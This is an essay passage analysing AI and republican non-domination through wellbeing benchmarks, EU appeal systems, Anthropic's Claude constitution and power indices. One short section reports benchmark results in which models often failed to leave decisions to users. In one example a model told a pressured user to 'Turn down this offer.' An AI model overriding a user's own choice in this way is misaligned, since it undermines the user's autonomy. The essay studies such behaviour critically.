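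A trial like this takes months. Benchmarks are quicker because they score a model's answers instead of following people's lives. Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*, tested 28 models with 1,229 questions covering seven dimensions of a good life, from close relationships to faith and spirituality. The best model's overall score was 72. Each overall score is the geometric mean of the seven dimension scores, which penalises a model for doing badly on any one of them. A model that scored 90 on six dimensions and 20 on the seventh would get about 73, whereas its ordinary average would be 80.

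The broadest recent benchmark is ImpactBench, which includes this earlier one. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) turns 26 benchmarks into 809 tests of how a model behaves in conversation. One AI model plays a teenager or an adult with a problem and puts pressure on the model under test for up to six turns, and another AI model judges the transcript. Across ten models and 48,540 conversations, the models showed desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the tests for it, but avoided harmful behaviour in only 53.1% of the tests for that. A majority of the outside experts agreed with the AI judge in 83.3% of the conversations they reviewed.

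The models did worse at leaving decisions to the user. In tests of agency and purpose, the two figures fell to 56.0% and 43.9%. In one conversation, a simulated user was weighing a stable job against an offer that meant moving away from family and friends. GPT-5.6 Terra, which had the highest overall scores, began by suggesting ways to compare the jobs. When the user became frustrated and demanded an answer, it wrote, "Turn down this offer."

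The table shows how far the four measures cover control, dependence and fear of a power-holder:

| | Control | Dependence | Fear of a power-holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| **IEEE 7010** | No separate domain, though it could come under government | No separate domain | No separate domain |
| **OpenAI and MIT trial** | Only people's control over their own chatbot use | Emotional dependence on the chatbot | No questions |
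| **Hilliard and colleagues' benchmark** | No separate dimension | No separate dimension | Only general worries about money, safety, food or housing |
| **ImpactBench** | Whether the model leaves decisions to the user | Whether the model encourages emotional dependence | No separate subject area |

The trial's dependence scale comes closest to measuring something a republican would want to know. One of its questions is whether the person could bear to lose access to the chatbot. OpenAI could badly hurt those who said they couldn't by withdrawing GPT-4o, which it did five months after the results came out. The trial probably included few such people, since the average dependence score after the first week was only 1.45. But the scale covers only the users' side of the relationship, so their answers could have been the same if an enforceable contract had stopped OpenAI from withdrawing the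 model.

ImpactBench has a similar gap. Its judge receives only the transcript and a description of the behaviour to look for, so its scores, like users' ratings, contain no information about who can change the model. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues point out a similar limit in the models' privacy scores, which were high but measure how the models behave in conversation, not how the companies handle people's data.

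Some general surveys include a question about freedom. The Gallup World Poll, for example, asks people whether they are satisfied with their freedom to choose what to do with their lives, but a slave with a kind master could truthfully answer yes.

### Fear, flattery and planning

A wellbeing measure with no questions about power might still detect domination through its psychological effects. In *Republicanism*, Pettit argues that people at another's mercy live with uncertainty that makes them anxious and makes planning hard. They also have to watch the powerful person's moods and stay in that person's favor.

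Sparrow expects the same symptoms even under a friendly superintelligence. People would have good reason to pander to it, much as dogs and cats try to please the people who feed them. They might live in fear that their luck would run out, and worrying about its reaction would make it harder for them to plan. Sparrow thinks many women and employees will recognise this from their own lives.

In *Being Free, Feeling Free*, Laborde (2024) uses the example of a lodger permanently at risk of eviction to illustrate the problem of planning. The lodger avoids getting close to people in the neighbourhood and keeps looking for somewhere else to live. A survey might well detect these effects without mentioning the landlord, because the lodger would report fewer friends nearby and more worry about housing.

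The survey would not show the cause, though, because moving to a new city for work can also leave someone with few friends and worried about rent. Other benefits can also hide the symptoms. If fear of eviction lowers the lodger's life satisfaction by half a point and an unusually low rent raises it by the same amount, the lodger would report the same satisfaction as a secure tenant who paid the full rent.

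Symptoms also depend on people knowing, or at least suspecting, that someone has power over them. Sparrow acknowledges this when discussing Pettit's eyeball test. The test shows whether people *feel* dominated, but it shows whether they *are* dominated only if they judge their relationships accurately. Office A's claimants misjudge their relationship with the director because they have never heard of the director's override.

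### What control is worth to people

People who are aware of their position often care about more than how they are treated. In *Introducing Procedural Utility* (2004), the economists Bruno Frey, Matthias Benz and Alois Stutzer argue that people also get wellbeing from how decisions are made. For instance, someone may be happier having had a vote, even if the result would have been the same without it.

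Swiss cantons differ in how easily citizens can force a referendum or propose a law. In *Happiness, Economy and Institutions* (2000), Frey and Stutzer scored each canton from 1 to 6 for these rights and compared the scores with survey answers from about 6,000 residents. Each extra point was associated with a 2.8 percentage point higher share of people who said they were completely satisfied with their lives.

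Direct democracy might make people happier just by producing better policies. To test this, Frey and Stutzer compared citizens with foreign residents, who live under the same policies but can't vote. Foreigners were also more satisfied in the more democratic cantons, but the difference was smaller than for citizens. Frey and Stutzer attribute the extra gain among citizens to the right to take part.

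Frey and Stutzer's link between direct democracy and life satisfaction may not hold up. *Direct Democracy and Life Satisfaction Revisited* (Dorn, Fischer and colleagues, 2008) reports no robust link in newer Swiss data after allowing for cultural differences between the language regions. Evidence from work is consistent with the original finding, however. Benz and Frey found that self-employed people were more satisfied with their jobs than employees with similar pay and hours, and they put this down to not having a boss. Personality may also play a part, since people who are happiest working alone are more likely to become self-employed.

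An experiment avoids some of these problems because the researchers decide who has control and can measure its value in money. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz did this in four steps:

1. They put one person, the principal, in charge of a project. The principal chose between two versions of it and decided how much effort to pay for. More effort gave the project a better chance of success.
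2. The principal could hand both choices to another participant, the agent, who might prefer the other version. The principal stated the lowest level of effort by the agent that would make handing over acceptable.
3. At exactly that level, the principal should have been indifferent between keeping control and giving it up. Each option amounted to a lottery with known prizes and odds.
4. Later, the researchers offered the principal the same two lotteries with no decision attached, and found out how much guaranteed money each was worth to them.

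If principals had cared only about money and risk, the two lotteries would have been worth the same. On average, the lottery they got by handing over control was worth 16.7% more. A principal whose own project was worth 100 points would therefore give up control only for a lottery worth about 117. The premium was larger when more money was at stake.

This doesn't show why people wanted control. They might have enjoyed choosing or liked having power over the agent. *Freedom, Power and Interference* (Neri and Rommeswinkel, 2014) reports a later experiment designed to separate these motives. Participants cared most about not having someone else interfere in their results. That preference is much closer to the republican complaint than a taste for power is.

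An evaluator could use a similar method outside the laboratory by explaining the override to Office A's claimants and then asking how much of their benefit they would give up to have an appeals panel. The 16.7% figure wouldn't apply to them, since it comes from short games between strangers, and people who live on benefits may have little to spare. The method also measures what control is worth to people who have just learned that they lack it, whereas an ordinary wellbeing survey would question claimants who hadn't been told about the override.

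### Slavery and material conditions

Slavery in the American South allows a historical test, because owners undoubtedly dominated the people they enslaved. In *Time on the Cross* (1974), the economic historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman used plantation records and census data to compare enslaved people's material conditions with those of free workers. They estimated that the average slave's diet provided over 10% more energy than a free man's diet in 1879. They put slaves' life expectancy at birth at 36 years, four years less than for white Americans but about the same as in France. Their figure for cities such as New York and Manchester was 24 years.

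If Fogel and Engerman's figures were right, an evaluator who looked only at food and lifespan would have rated many enslaved people as better off than free factory workers. Fogel and Engerman did not intend their figures as a defense of slavery.

In *Development as Freedom* (1999), Sen used Fogel and Engerman's work on slavery to argue that how people arrive at results matters, as well as the results themselves. He called the final results alone "culmination outcomes" and the results together with the process "comprehensive outcomes". Enslaved people ran away despite their supposed material advantages. After emancipation, many planters tried to rebuild their work gangs, in which field hands had worked in step at a pace set by a driver. According to Fogel and Engerman, the planters offered wages more than double what the same people had received as slaves, but couldn't keep the gangs going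 without force.

This looks like a very large version of the decision-rights experiment, with people turning down a lot of money to keep control of their own work, but both halves of the comparison have problems.

In *Reckoning with Slavery* (1976), Richard Sutch argued that Fogel and Engerman had overstated how well enslaved people ate. Richard Steckel studied the heights recorded when traders shipped enslaved people along the coast, and reported in *A Peculiar Population* (1986) that the children were extremely short, a sign of very poor nutrition. He also estimated that enslaved children were about twice as likely as American children in general to die before age five.

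The dispute over how often enslaved people were whipped shows how an average can conceal fear. Fogel and Engerman counted 160 whippings over two years in one Louisiana planter's diary, which they expressed as 0.7 whippings per field hand per year. Herbert Gutman replied in *Slavery and the Numbers Game* (1975) that, on the same figures, someone on the plantation was whipped every four or five days. A person who was never whipped would still have seen or heard of whippings often, and would have known that the planter could order the same for them.

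These corrections help the defender of welfare-based evaluation, because if enslaved children were stunted and dying, good welfare data would have shown that something was terribly wrong. They also make the case a weaker example of people who fared well under domination, though they don't affect the example of the kindly master.

Freedpeople had other reasons to refuse gang labour. Gang work was exhausting, and planters who were short of cash after the war often paid late or not at all. Many women left the fields to look after their families. Roger Ransom and Richard Sutch estimated in *One Kind of Freedom* (1977) that the hours worked per head in the freed population fell by 28% to 37%. People were avoiding long hours and unreliable employers as well as a driver's orders, so their refusal shows that they found the old arrangement very bad, but not how much of that was due to domination.

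The test also became possible only after emancipation, when people could refuse. A survey of slaves would have been almost worthless, since few would have risked criticising their owners. Even in the 1930s, when a government project interviewed former slaves, fear or politeness seems to have affected what they said. Paul Escott found in *Slavery Remembered* (1979) that they described their treatment less favourably to Black interviewers than to white ones. If dominated people flatter the powerful, as Pettit and Sparrow predict, some of that flattery will appear in survey answers and make the power-holder look better.

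### Being free and feeling free

Laborde separates the fact of domination from the experience of it. "Feeling free" here covers both what people believe about their position and how they feel about it. That makes four combinations:

| | Feels free | Feels unfree |
|---|---|---|
| **Dominated** | A slave who is unaware of being a slave | A slave who knows it and worries about what the owner will do |
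| **Not dominated** | A citizen who has secure rights and knows it | A free person who wrongly believes she is a slave |

An evaluator who treated distress as a sign of domination would wrongly classify the unaware slave as free and the mistaken free person as dominated. The evaluator would usually be right about the worried slave and the secure citizen, but not always. A slave who fully understands the owner's power might feel calm because the owner has always been kind, and a citizen with excellent legal protection might be miserable after a bereavement.

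These errors can make a survey unreliable for detecting domination. Suppose a firm dominates 100 of the 1,000 people who use its software, and 60 of those 100 report high anxiety. If a fifth of the other 900 also report high anxiety for unrelated reasons, the survey finds 240 anxious users. Three-quarters of them are not dominated, and the survey misses 40 of the users who are.

An evaluator could ask claimants more specific questions, such as whether anyone could stop their benefit without giving a reason, and whether they had ever kept quiet to avoid annoying an official. Honest answers would distinguish the worried slave from the bereaved citizen. They would not reveal domination at Office A, because claimants there would mistakenly say that no one could stop their benefit at will.

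Laborde thinks feelings also matter because they can make unfreedom worse. On this view, a slave who knows they are a slave is less free than one who doesn't, since the knowledge brings constant worry and burdensome precautions. Wellbeing surveys could then help measure how severe domination is. But the view also implies, awkwardly, that telling Office A's claimants about the override would make them less free, at least until they got rid of it. It seems better to say that the news would make them more anxious without changing how free they are, and would give them a chance to do something about the override.

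Laborde argues that feeling unfree can be part of what makes someone unfree in cases of what Laborde calls "contingent domination". These cases fall between the power of a slave owner, which law and custom support, and that of an opportunistic mugger, which they don't. For example, a police officer might get away with mistreating a young Black man if colleagues happened to be willing to cover it up. The law forbids this, but local prejudice sometimes prevents its enforcement. Laborde accepts that freedom depends on probability in such cases, because it is uncertain whether the officer has the power at all.

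Outsiders would find that probability hard to estimate. The risk for an average citizen is very low, but it may be much higher for a young man of a certain race, in a certain district, wearing certain clothes. There is no obvious place to stop adding details. People who live with the risk often know more about it. Black parents in the United States, for example, draw on the experiences of their families and neighbours to teach their children how to behave around the police. Laborde concludes that under contingent domination, people are unfree to the extent that they have good grounds for believing they are.

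Those grounds have to be true. On Laborde's account, a man who sincerely thinks feminists dominate him is wrong if the facts don't support him. People who really are vulnerable can also mistake the source of the danger. Women may fear attacks by strangers more than violence at home, although the evidence suggests the home is more dangerous.

An evaluator of AI could find the same situation in an office whose rules looked excellent. Suppose Office B's written appeals procedure was the same for everyone, but its appeals panel almost always sided with the director when the claimant was an immigrant. Immigrant claimants would soon hear from one another that appealing was pointless. If a survey found that they were far more anxious about their benefits than other claimants, the evaluator would have a reason to ask them why, and then check their answers against the panel's past decisions.

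## Institutional indicators: exit, rules and the power to contest

Republicans think a search for domination should start with the institution that holds power, not with the wellbeing of the people under it. An evaluator can examine that institution by reading an appeals panel's past decisions.

### Lovett's three factors

Republicans usually think of domination as dependence on arbitrary power, as Lovett notes in *What counts as arbitrary power?*. In *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010), Lovett breaks this idea into three factors. A company dominates its users, for example, if they would find it unreasonably costly to leave, if it has more power over them than they have over it, and if nothing checks how it uses that power. An evaluator could turn these factors into questions about an AI service:

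| Factor | Questions | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| **Dependence** | What would users lose by leaving? Can they take their work and data with them? Does a different company control the alternatives? | Trial moves to a rival service, contracts, market shares |
| **Imbalance of power** | Can the provider change the model, raise the price or suspend an account? What can a user do in return? | Terms of service, technical permissions, past cases |
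| **Arbitrariness** | Which rules limit the provider? Who can change those rules, and who enforces them? | Laws, contracts, internal rules, records of appeals |

On Lovett's account, domination requires all three factors. This helps answer the charge that republicans find domination everywhere, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the problem of "cheap domination". The provider of a free chatbot with a dozen good rivals could change its rules every week without dominating a casual user, who can leave in a minute. An evaluator therefore shouldn't average the three factors, because a very unequal and unchecked relationship would then score badly even if people could leave it without losing anything.

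The number of people who leave a service is a poor measure of how much its users depend on it. Users may stay because they love the service or because they are stuck with it, and both were probably true of many who protested at the withdrawal of GPT-4o. Evaluators would do better to pay twenty users to move to a rival for a month and to record the hours, money and work those users lose. Even an easy move doesn't help if people end up under the same power-holder, as when a job applicant turns to another employer that uses the same vendor's software.

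The two benefit offices are the same on the first two factors. Claimants at either office have nowhere else to apply, and both directors have far more power over claimants than claimants have over them. The offices differ only in arbitrariness, because only Office B has rules and a panel that limit overrides.

### The eyeball test

Lovett's factors don't settle how much protection is enough. Pettit's answer is the eyeball test, which people fail only if they have good reason to fear or defer to someone because of that person's power over their basic liberties. Other reasons for deference, such as wanting someone's affection, don't count. A timid person with excellent legal protection therefore passes, and a defiant person without any fails.

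With AI, an evaluator has to apply the test to the people behind the system. Suppose a freelance translator gets all her work through one company's AI platform. The test is whether, if she knew all the rules, she would have good reason to hesitate before criticising the company in public. She would if the company could suspend her account whenever it liked, but probably not if her contract allowed suspension only for listed offences and a tribunal could quickly restore the account.

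The test concerns reasons rather than feelings, so it can also distinguish the two benefit offices. No claimant at Office A fears the director, but a fully informed claimant would have good reason to avoid displeasing the director.

The test is hard to score, partly because Pettit uses local standards to determine which reasons are good. In a country where everyone expects employers to read staff messages, two evaluators might disagree about whether a worker who avoids certain subjects is afraid or merely sensible.

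Pettit also lists five ways in which power over a single choice can vary:

- how comfortable the power-holder would be with interfering
- whether the power is a passing opportunity or a lasting advantage
- whether the power-holder ever uses it
- whether the power-holder could remove an option, penalise it or misrepresent it
- how many obstacles stand in the way, and how serious they are

There is no obvious way to weigh these against each other. One company might be able to suspend any account for a day at will, while another could mislead its users for years, but only if two executives agreed. The first item is also an odd one for a republican to include, since an evaluator who used it would give a master a better score for being kind.

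Pettit avoids the problem by treating freedom as a status that people share equally, rather than a quantity to add up. That is enough to describe a free society, but an evaluator comparing ten AI services would learn only whether each one passes or fails. Other writers have therefore proposed numerical indices.

Pettit allows that the law need not provide all the protection, because social norms and the fear of losing people's good opinion can sometimes restrain the powerful. Bad publicity is at least an outside check on an AI company, unlike the company's own good intentions. But it works best for large groups with a complaint that journalists find interesting, so it would not protect the translator.

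### Explanation and human review

Whether power is arbitrary depends largely on whether people can contest it. An evaluator needs to know who may appeal and to whom, how difficult it is to appeal, how often appeals succeed, and whether the power-holder has to comply with the decision.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. An organisation may make them if they are necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law allows them. In the first two cases, the person can give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can count as such a decision if lenders rely heavily on the score, so a credit agency can't escape the rule just because a bank employee signs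 the loan refusal.

If a bank's software refuses someone a loan, the person who reviews the decision may well work for the bank and can simply agree with the software. The applicant can then complain to a data protection authority or go to court. Either can issue orders that bind the bank, but few people would sue over a small loan.

Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that people make with the help of certain high-risk AI systems, such as those for credit scoring or hiring. Someone who suffers a serious adverse effect can ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The explanation may help them appeal elsewhere, but the article doesn't entitle them to a new decision.

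These rights would do little for Office A's claimants. The AI approves their claims, and the danger is that the director will override it. Article 22 doesn't cover an override because a human makes it, and Article 86 may not either, since the director would be rejecting the system's output rather than relying on it. A right to human review is meant to protect people from software, so at Office A it would only send claimants to another official like the director.

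### The EU's dispute bodies

The EU's Digital Services Act has produced much more evidence about appeals. If an online platform removes someone's post or suspends their account, the user can complain to the platform, which is not allowed to decide the complaint by software alone. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users contested 165 million decisions in this way over the Act's first two years, and that platforms reversed about 30% of them.

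Users can also go to an independent dispute body. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) count eleven in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*. All are currently free for users, and the platform pays the fees regardless of who wins. But the bodies' decisions are not binding, as the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán states in *Second Out-of-Court Dispute Settlement Body in Ireland certified* (2026). Platforms only have to engage with them in good faith.

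| | Who can use it | Who decides | Latest reversal rate | Must the organisation comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GDPR, Article 22** | People facing serious decisions made only by software | A human, often at the same organisation | No EU-wide figure | It makes the new decision itself |
| **AI Act, Article 86** | People seriously affected by decisions based on listed high-risk systems | No one; it is a right to an explanation | None | It must explain, not reverse |
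| **Platform complaints** | Users of online platforms | The platform | About 30% | It makes the new decision itself |
| **Dispute bodies** | Users of online platforms | A certified independent body | 74% at Appeals Centre Europe | No |

Appeals Centre Europe, based in Dublin, received 43,000 disputes in the year to September 2026 and overturned 74% of the decisions whose content it could review, according to its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026), published in November. The figure in its previous report was 59%.

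The words "could review" matter a great deal. The Centre needs the platform to send it the disputed post, and if the platform doesn't, the Centre may decide for the user by default. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) gives the full breakdown:

| Decision | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Overturned by default | 7,378 | 72% |
| Overturned after review | 1,714 | 17% |
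| Upheld after review | 1,193 | 12% |

The Centre overturned 59% of the decisions it reviewed, or 88% if default decisions are counted. Both figures are correct, but quoting the second treats thousands of unexamined cases as platform errors. The Sun Malaysia's *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases* reports that YouTube made a similar complaint about the Centre's first report. But the platforms cause the gap between the two rates by not sending the content. In the year to September 2026, the Centre asked Google for more than 850 items and received two.

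The Centre also has limited grounds for overturning a decision. It considers whether the platform followed its own policies, including any exceptions based on human rights. A platform could therefore lose fewer disputes by rewriting a policy, much as an AI developer in Illinois can rewrite the framework that its auditor applies.

None of this necessarily helps chatbot users. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) reports that the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine in August 2026. That brings extra duties, but the Act gives these complaint and dispute rights to users of online platforms, which are a separate category. Someone who loses a ChatGPT account probably can't use this designation to take OpenAI to a dispute body.

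### Two ways to read a reversal rate

A 74% reversal rate might mean that appeals work well and reviewers aren't afraid of the platforms. It might also mean that the platforms make bad decisions. We can't use it to work out how many decisions are wrong, because people choose whether to appeal. A platform that made a million decisions and got 99% of them right would still have made 10,000 mistakes. If 100 users appealed and reviewers reversed the 74 decisions that were wrong, the reversal rate would be 74%.

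How dispute bodies earn money could also affect the rate. Sullivan and colleagues argue that the fee structure rewards quantity over quality. If a body earns more by handling more disputes, and users prefer bodies that tend to side with them, it has a reason to rule in their favor. This doesn't show that any body has done so, and Sullivan and colleagues call for empirical study.

A low rate is no easier to interpret. It could mean that the first decisions were good, that the reviewers were timid, or that users with strong cases had given up. The Appeals Centre overturned only 35% of the account suspensions it reviewed, but it reviewed fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible requests. Platforms supplied the content in those cases, and they may have found that easier where the violation was clear.

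An evaluator could reduce this ambiguity by having independent reviewers check a random sample of decisions, including ones that nobody appealed. If the reviewers found 2% of the sample wrong and users won 74% of their appeals, the platform would be deciding well and correcting many of the errors that users appealed. If the reviewers found 30% wrong and users won 2% of their appeals, the appeals process would be failing.

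### Appeals that change nothing

A user can win an appeal and still get nothing. User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, tracks what platforms do after its decisions. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports its figures. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and their co-authors work for a company that sells content moderation software and advice. They all have an interest in the system's success, which makes their worst figures more believable.

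User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings. The final treatment of the content matched User Rights' conclusion almost 90% of the time at TikTok, but only about 13% of the time at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Complainants got what they wanted in 69% of cases at TikTok and fewer than 7% at Meta.

A platform makes an appeal useless when it withholds the content, which prevents a review of the post itself, and then ignores the default decision. Missing information was behind 66% of User Rights' decisions in cases where it expected platforms to provide restricted content. Meta could reply that it has no reason to restore a post no one has judged, but that reply is weak if Meta withheld the post.

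The problem is general enough that the European Commission commissioned outside research on it. The Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, published in November 2026, lists the implementation of decisions as one of five problem areas. The others include fees, the exchange of information and how platforms tell users that dispute bodies exist.

To catch a paper appeal, an evaluator has to follow cases from the original mistake to the final result. Suppose a platform wrongly suspends 1,000 accounts:

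| Stage | People remaining |
|---|---|
| Wrongly suspended | 1,000 |
| Learn that they can appeal | 400 |
| Appeal | 100 |
| Get a decision | 80 |
| Win | 60 |
| Get the account back | 6 |

The platform could advertise a 75% success rate because 60 of the 80 people who got a decision won, even though only 0.6% of those it wrongly suspended got their accounts back. The Appeals Centre also took 65 days on average to reach a decision, and a translator who lives on her weekly earnings might have lost her clients by then.

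Tracking cases to their final outcome would expose Meta's record, but it could make TikTok's look better than it is. The dispute bodies' decisions don't bind either company. If TikTok complies just because its managers think it should, its users get their posts back only with the company's permission. Reversal and compliance rates measure outcomes, so a benevolent power-holder can score well on them, as it can on a satisfaction survey.

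The Commission can fine platforms that don't engage in good faith, and users can still go to court, so TikTok's compliance doesn't depend only on goodwill. An evaluator would need to find out what would happen if TikTok stopped complying. At Office B, the panel can restore a benefit itself, even if the director doesn't cooperate.

Office B's panel has never heard a case, so it has no reversal rate. The evaluator could send it invented overrides, a few of them plainly unjustified, without telling the panel which cases were tests. If the panel restored the benefit in the unjustified cases and the payments system carried out its orders, the evaluator would have good evidence that the appeal process worked before any claimant had to depend on it.

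### What explanations are for

People can't contest power they don't know about or understand. Lazar argues that the powerful owe explanations mainly to the political community that authorises them, not just to the individuals they make decisions about. Any reasonably competent citizen should be able to find out whether those who govern are following proper procedures and have the right to govern. This applies to companies too, since a platform that decides what millions of people may post is governing them.

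Lazar's example is Robodebt, an Australian government system that sent thousands of people demands to repay benefits. A class action revealed that the system averaged people's incomes in a way the law did not allow. A recipient who received an explanation might have corrected their own debt, but once the public learned the rule, everyone could see that the government had no right to apply it to anyone.

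One objection is that results matter more than explanations. Most people would prefer a medicine that works for unknown reasons to a less effective one that doctors understand. Lazar replies that medicine is a special case, because researchers can test drugs in trials and patients usually have good reason to trust that their doctors share their goals. No test can show whether a defendant kept in jail would have committed a crime if released. Lazar adds that people have good reason to overthrow even a wise and benign dictator.

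Lazar therefore holds that explanation is necessary but not sufficient, because people must also be able to challenge decisions and replace those who make them. Office A's director could publish a perfectly clear rule allowing overrides at will and, like the dictator in Maas's example, lose no power.

### Participation with teeth

Maas argues that developers dominate the people their systems affect for three reasons. Developers make the important decisions, their systems are often too opaque for anyone to hold developers to account, and wider legal and economic structures strengthen developers while weakening everyone else. Making a model easier to explain addresses only part of this problem, so Maas calls for "design for non-domination", which would change the institutions around a system as well as its software.

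Many companies and public bodies consult people while designing AI systems. Maas thinks consultation achieves little if the developer can ignore it, and wants the law to give the people consulted "participation teeth". Suppose a hospital asks a group of patients about a program that decides who sees a doctor first. They object that it ranks people with poor English too low, but the hospital launches it anyway. If the patients had participation teeth, they could make the hospital fix the problem or justify itself to a regulator able to stop the launch.

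An evaluator can therefore examine what happened the last time participants said no, and need not count workshops. But the power to block a decision also needs a check. If twelve patients could veto any program, they would have power over every other patient in the district, and someone would have to decide how to choose them and who could overrule them.

### Democratic legitimacy

The same issue arises for the bodies that govern AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2022), Eva Erman and Markus Furendal observe that writers on AI governance often treat it as a way of securing good outcomes and avoiding bad ones. They accept that outcomes matter but think this approach can miss how the rules were made. In their view, good governance also needs political legitimacy, which requires at least a democratic minimum. They conclude that much of the global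 governance of AI lacks important features of legitimacy, and that handing certain kinds of decision to AI systems would make things worse.

Suppose a group of companies and a public agency adopt the same excellent safety standard and have identical accident rates. Judged by these results, the two arrangements are equally good. But the companies can drop the standard at their next meeting, while the agency answers to an elected legislature that can rewrite the standard or replace the agency's head. Erman and Furendal would give a reason to prefer the agency.

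An official can dominate people even when the official's power is democratically legitimate. A legislature could vote, after a fair election and a long debate, to create Office A and give its director unlimited power over claims. Claimants would then depend on the director's goodwill from day to day. Pettit's account of public power is more demanding than a test of democratic origin, because it requires standing limits on what officials can do, such as entrenched rights, as well as the control that citizens have through elections and protest.

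### Anthropic's questions for Claude

Some of these ideas now appear in a developer's instructions to its own model. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, a long document that describes the character and values it wants the model to have and that it uses in training. One part deals with people who might use AI to gain or keep power illegitimately. Anthropic wants Claude to judge legitimacy by three things:

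- **Process:** whether people gain or use the power by methods widely recognised as fair, or by fraud, coercion or getting around the law.
- **Accountability:** whether the power remains subject to meaningful checks, so that others can contest or undo it later.
- **Transparency:** whether people act openly or rely on concealment.

These questions are close to the ones a republican theorist would ask, especially the one about accountability. Anthropic also wants Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks.

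The same questions have mixed answers when applied to Anthropic's power over Claude and the people who use it. The company does best on transparency, because anyone can read Claude's constitution. Lazar called publishing an earlier version a positive step but said it was still unclear how Claude applied it. On process, Anthropic broke no rule by writing the constitution, but the people who use Claude had no vote on it.

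Accountability is the weakest point. Anthropic can revise the constitution when it likes, and users cannot take a breach of it to an independent panel. The company also says that some of its specialised models don't fully fit the document. Laws such as Illinois's give outsiders some power over the company, but mainly where there is a risk of catastrophe.

Claude's refusals could obstruct a single executive who wanted help with something illegitimate, since that person would have to find another model or persuade colleagues to retrain this one. They are a much weaker check on the company as a whole, which decides how to train Claude and could train the refusals away. Similarly, a master who tells an overseer to disobey cruel orders makes cruelty less convenient, but can still replace the overseer.

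So the questions guide Claude's conduct but don't bind Anthropic, which wrote them. They would bind the company only if someone outside it could check that the models in use match the published text, and could block or reverse a change.

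## Formal measures and tests of power

Questions like Anthropic's require judgement, so two evaluators may answer them differently. Some researchers have tried to quantify power instead, but evaluators need to know what a number measures before relying on it. A measure of how much people can do can give a kind master's slave the same score as a free person. A measure of inequality in power will include a judge's power over a defendant, even if the judge answers to the law. Only a measure of whether power is checked would detect domination in the republican sense.

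### The AI Power Disparity Index

*The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) proposes an index of the power that the main groups involved in AI have over one another. It starts from the political scientist Robert Dahl's idea that one actor, A, has power over another, B, to the extent that A can change what B does, and it describes that power with six components. The table's example of an AI company and a university laboratory is invented.

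| Component | What it covers | The company's power over the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| **Bases** | Resources A can draw on | Money and computing power |
| **Means** | Ways A can use them to influence B | Research grants |
| **Scope** | Which of B's actions A can affect | What the laboratory studies |
| **Degree** | How far A changes the probability of each action | The chance that it studies the company's favourite topic rises from 20% to 60% |
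| **Cost to A** | What influencing B costs A | The grant money |
| **Cost to B** | What complying, or refusing, costs B | Time for its own questions, or the grant |

The paper describes the last component as the cost of complying in one place and as the cost of refusing in another. A republican would care more about the cost of refusing, because a laboratory that could easily find other funding is much less in the company's power.

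The index would cover at least four groups: academia, civil society, the technology sector and governments. That makes twelve relationships, since each group can have power over the other three. Kim and colleagues would also like to combine each group's relationships into an overall profile, but they warn that the components may not be comparable. For example, one company might have more money and another might be better at lobbying, and there is no obvious way to weigh one against the other.

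Nobody can calculate the index from the paper, because it doesn't fix any indicators, weights or scores. Kim and colleagues recommend that a panel of experts from all four groups choose them using the Delphi method. The panelists would answer questions anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and answer again until their views settle. The panel would also have to find the data. One possible indicator of a company's influence on politics is the number of press releases it issues, which Kim and colleagues admit is an imperfect guide.

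A finished index would measure how unequal power is, but Kim and colleagues limit it to power that someone exercises. They leave out "dispositional" power, which is what an actor could do, whether or not it ever does it. The index would therefore probably miss domination at Office A, the benefit office where the director has never overridden a claim but no one could reverse an override.

The index might give some information about checks, because it records power in both directions, including any power governments have over AI companies. But a government that can tax a company heavily might still be unable to stop it from suspending a translator's account. An evaluator would have to find out whether the government's power applies to the same decision as the company's.

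A second index, from *Measuring What Matters* (Mushkani, 2025), comes closer to measuring checks on power. It scores AI producers and their systems on participatory governance, inclusivity and diversity, transparency, and accountability, using data from websites, code repositories, outside assessments and expert interviews. It is meant to measure how far the people affected by a system can shape its objectives, data practices, safeguards and deployment. But a company could score well on participation by consulting its users often, even if it always made the final decisions itself.

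### Counting the goals a person can reach

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes a measure of human power for an AI system to increase, rather than for an outside evaluator to report. Heitzig and Potham hope that an AI that tried to give people more power, without guessing what they wanted to do with it, would be safer than one that pursued a fixed goal of its own.

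The measure roughly counts the goals a person could reach. The AI starts with a list of k possible goals. For each one, it estimates the probability, V, that the person would reach it if they wanted to. The person's power, W, is then:

W = log₂(V₁^ζ + V₂^ζ + … + Vₖ^ζ)

The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, which makes reliable options count for more than uncertain ones. Heitzig and Potham set it to 2 in their experiment. The logarithm expresses power in bits, so someone who can choose for certain between two goals has 1 bit, and someone who can choose among four has 2.

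In one of their examples, a person wants an AI to do either task A or task B, but the AI doesn't know which. The person has two buttons. If ζ is 2 and the person never presses the wrong button by mistake, the results are:

| What the AI does | V for task A | V for task B | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels the buttons and binds itself to follow the labels | 1 | 1 | log₂ 2 = 1 bit |
| Does task A without waiting | 1 | 0 | log₂ 1 = 0 bits |
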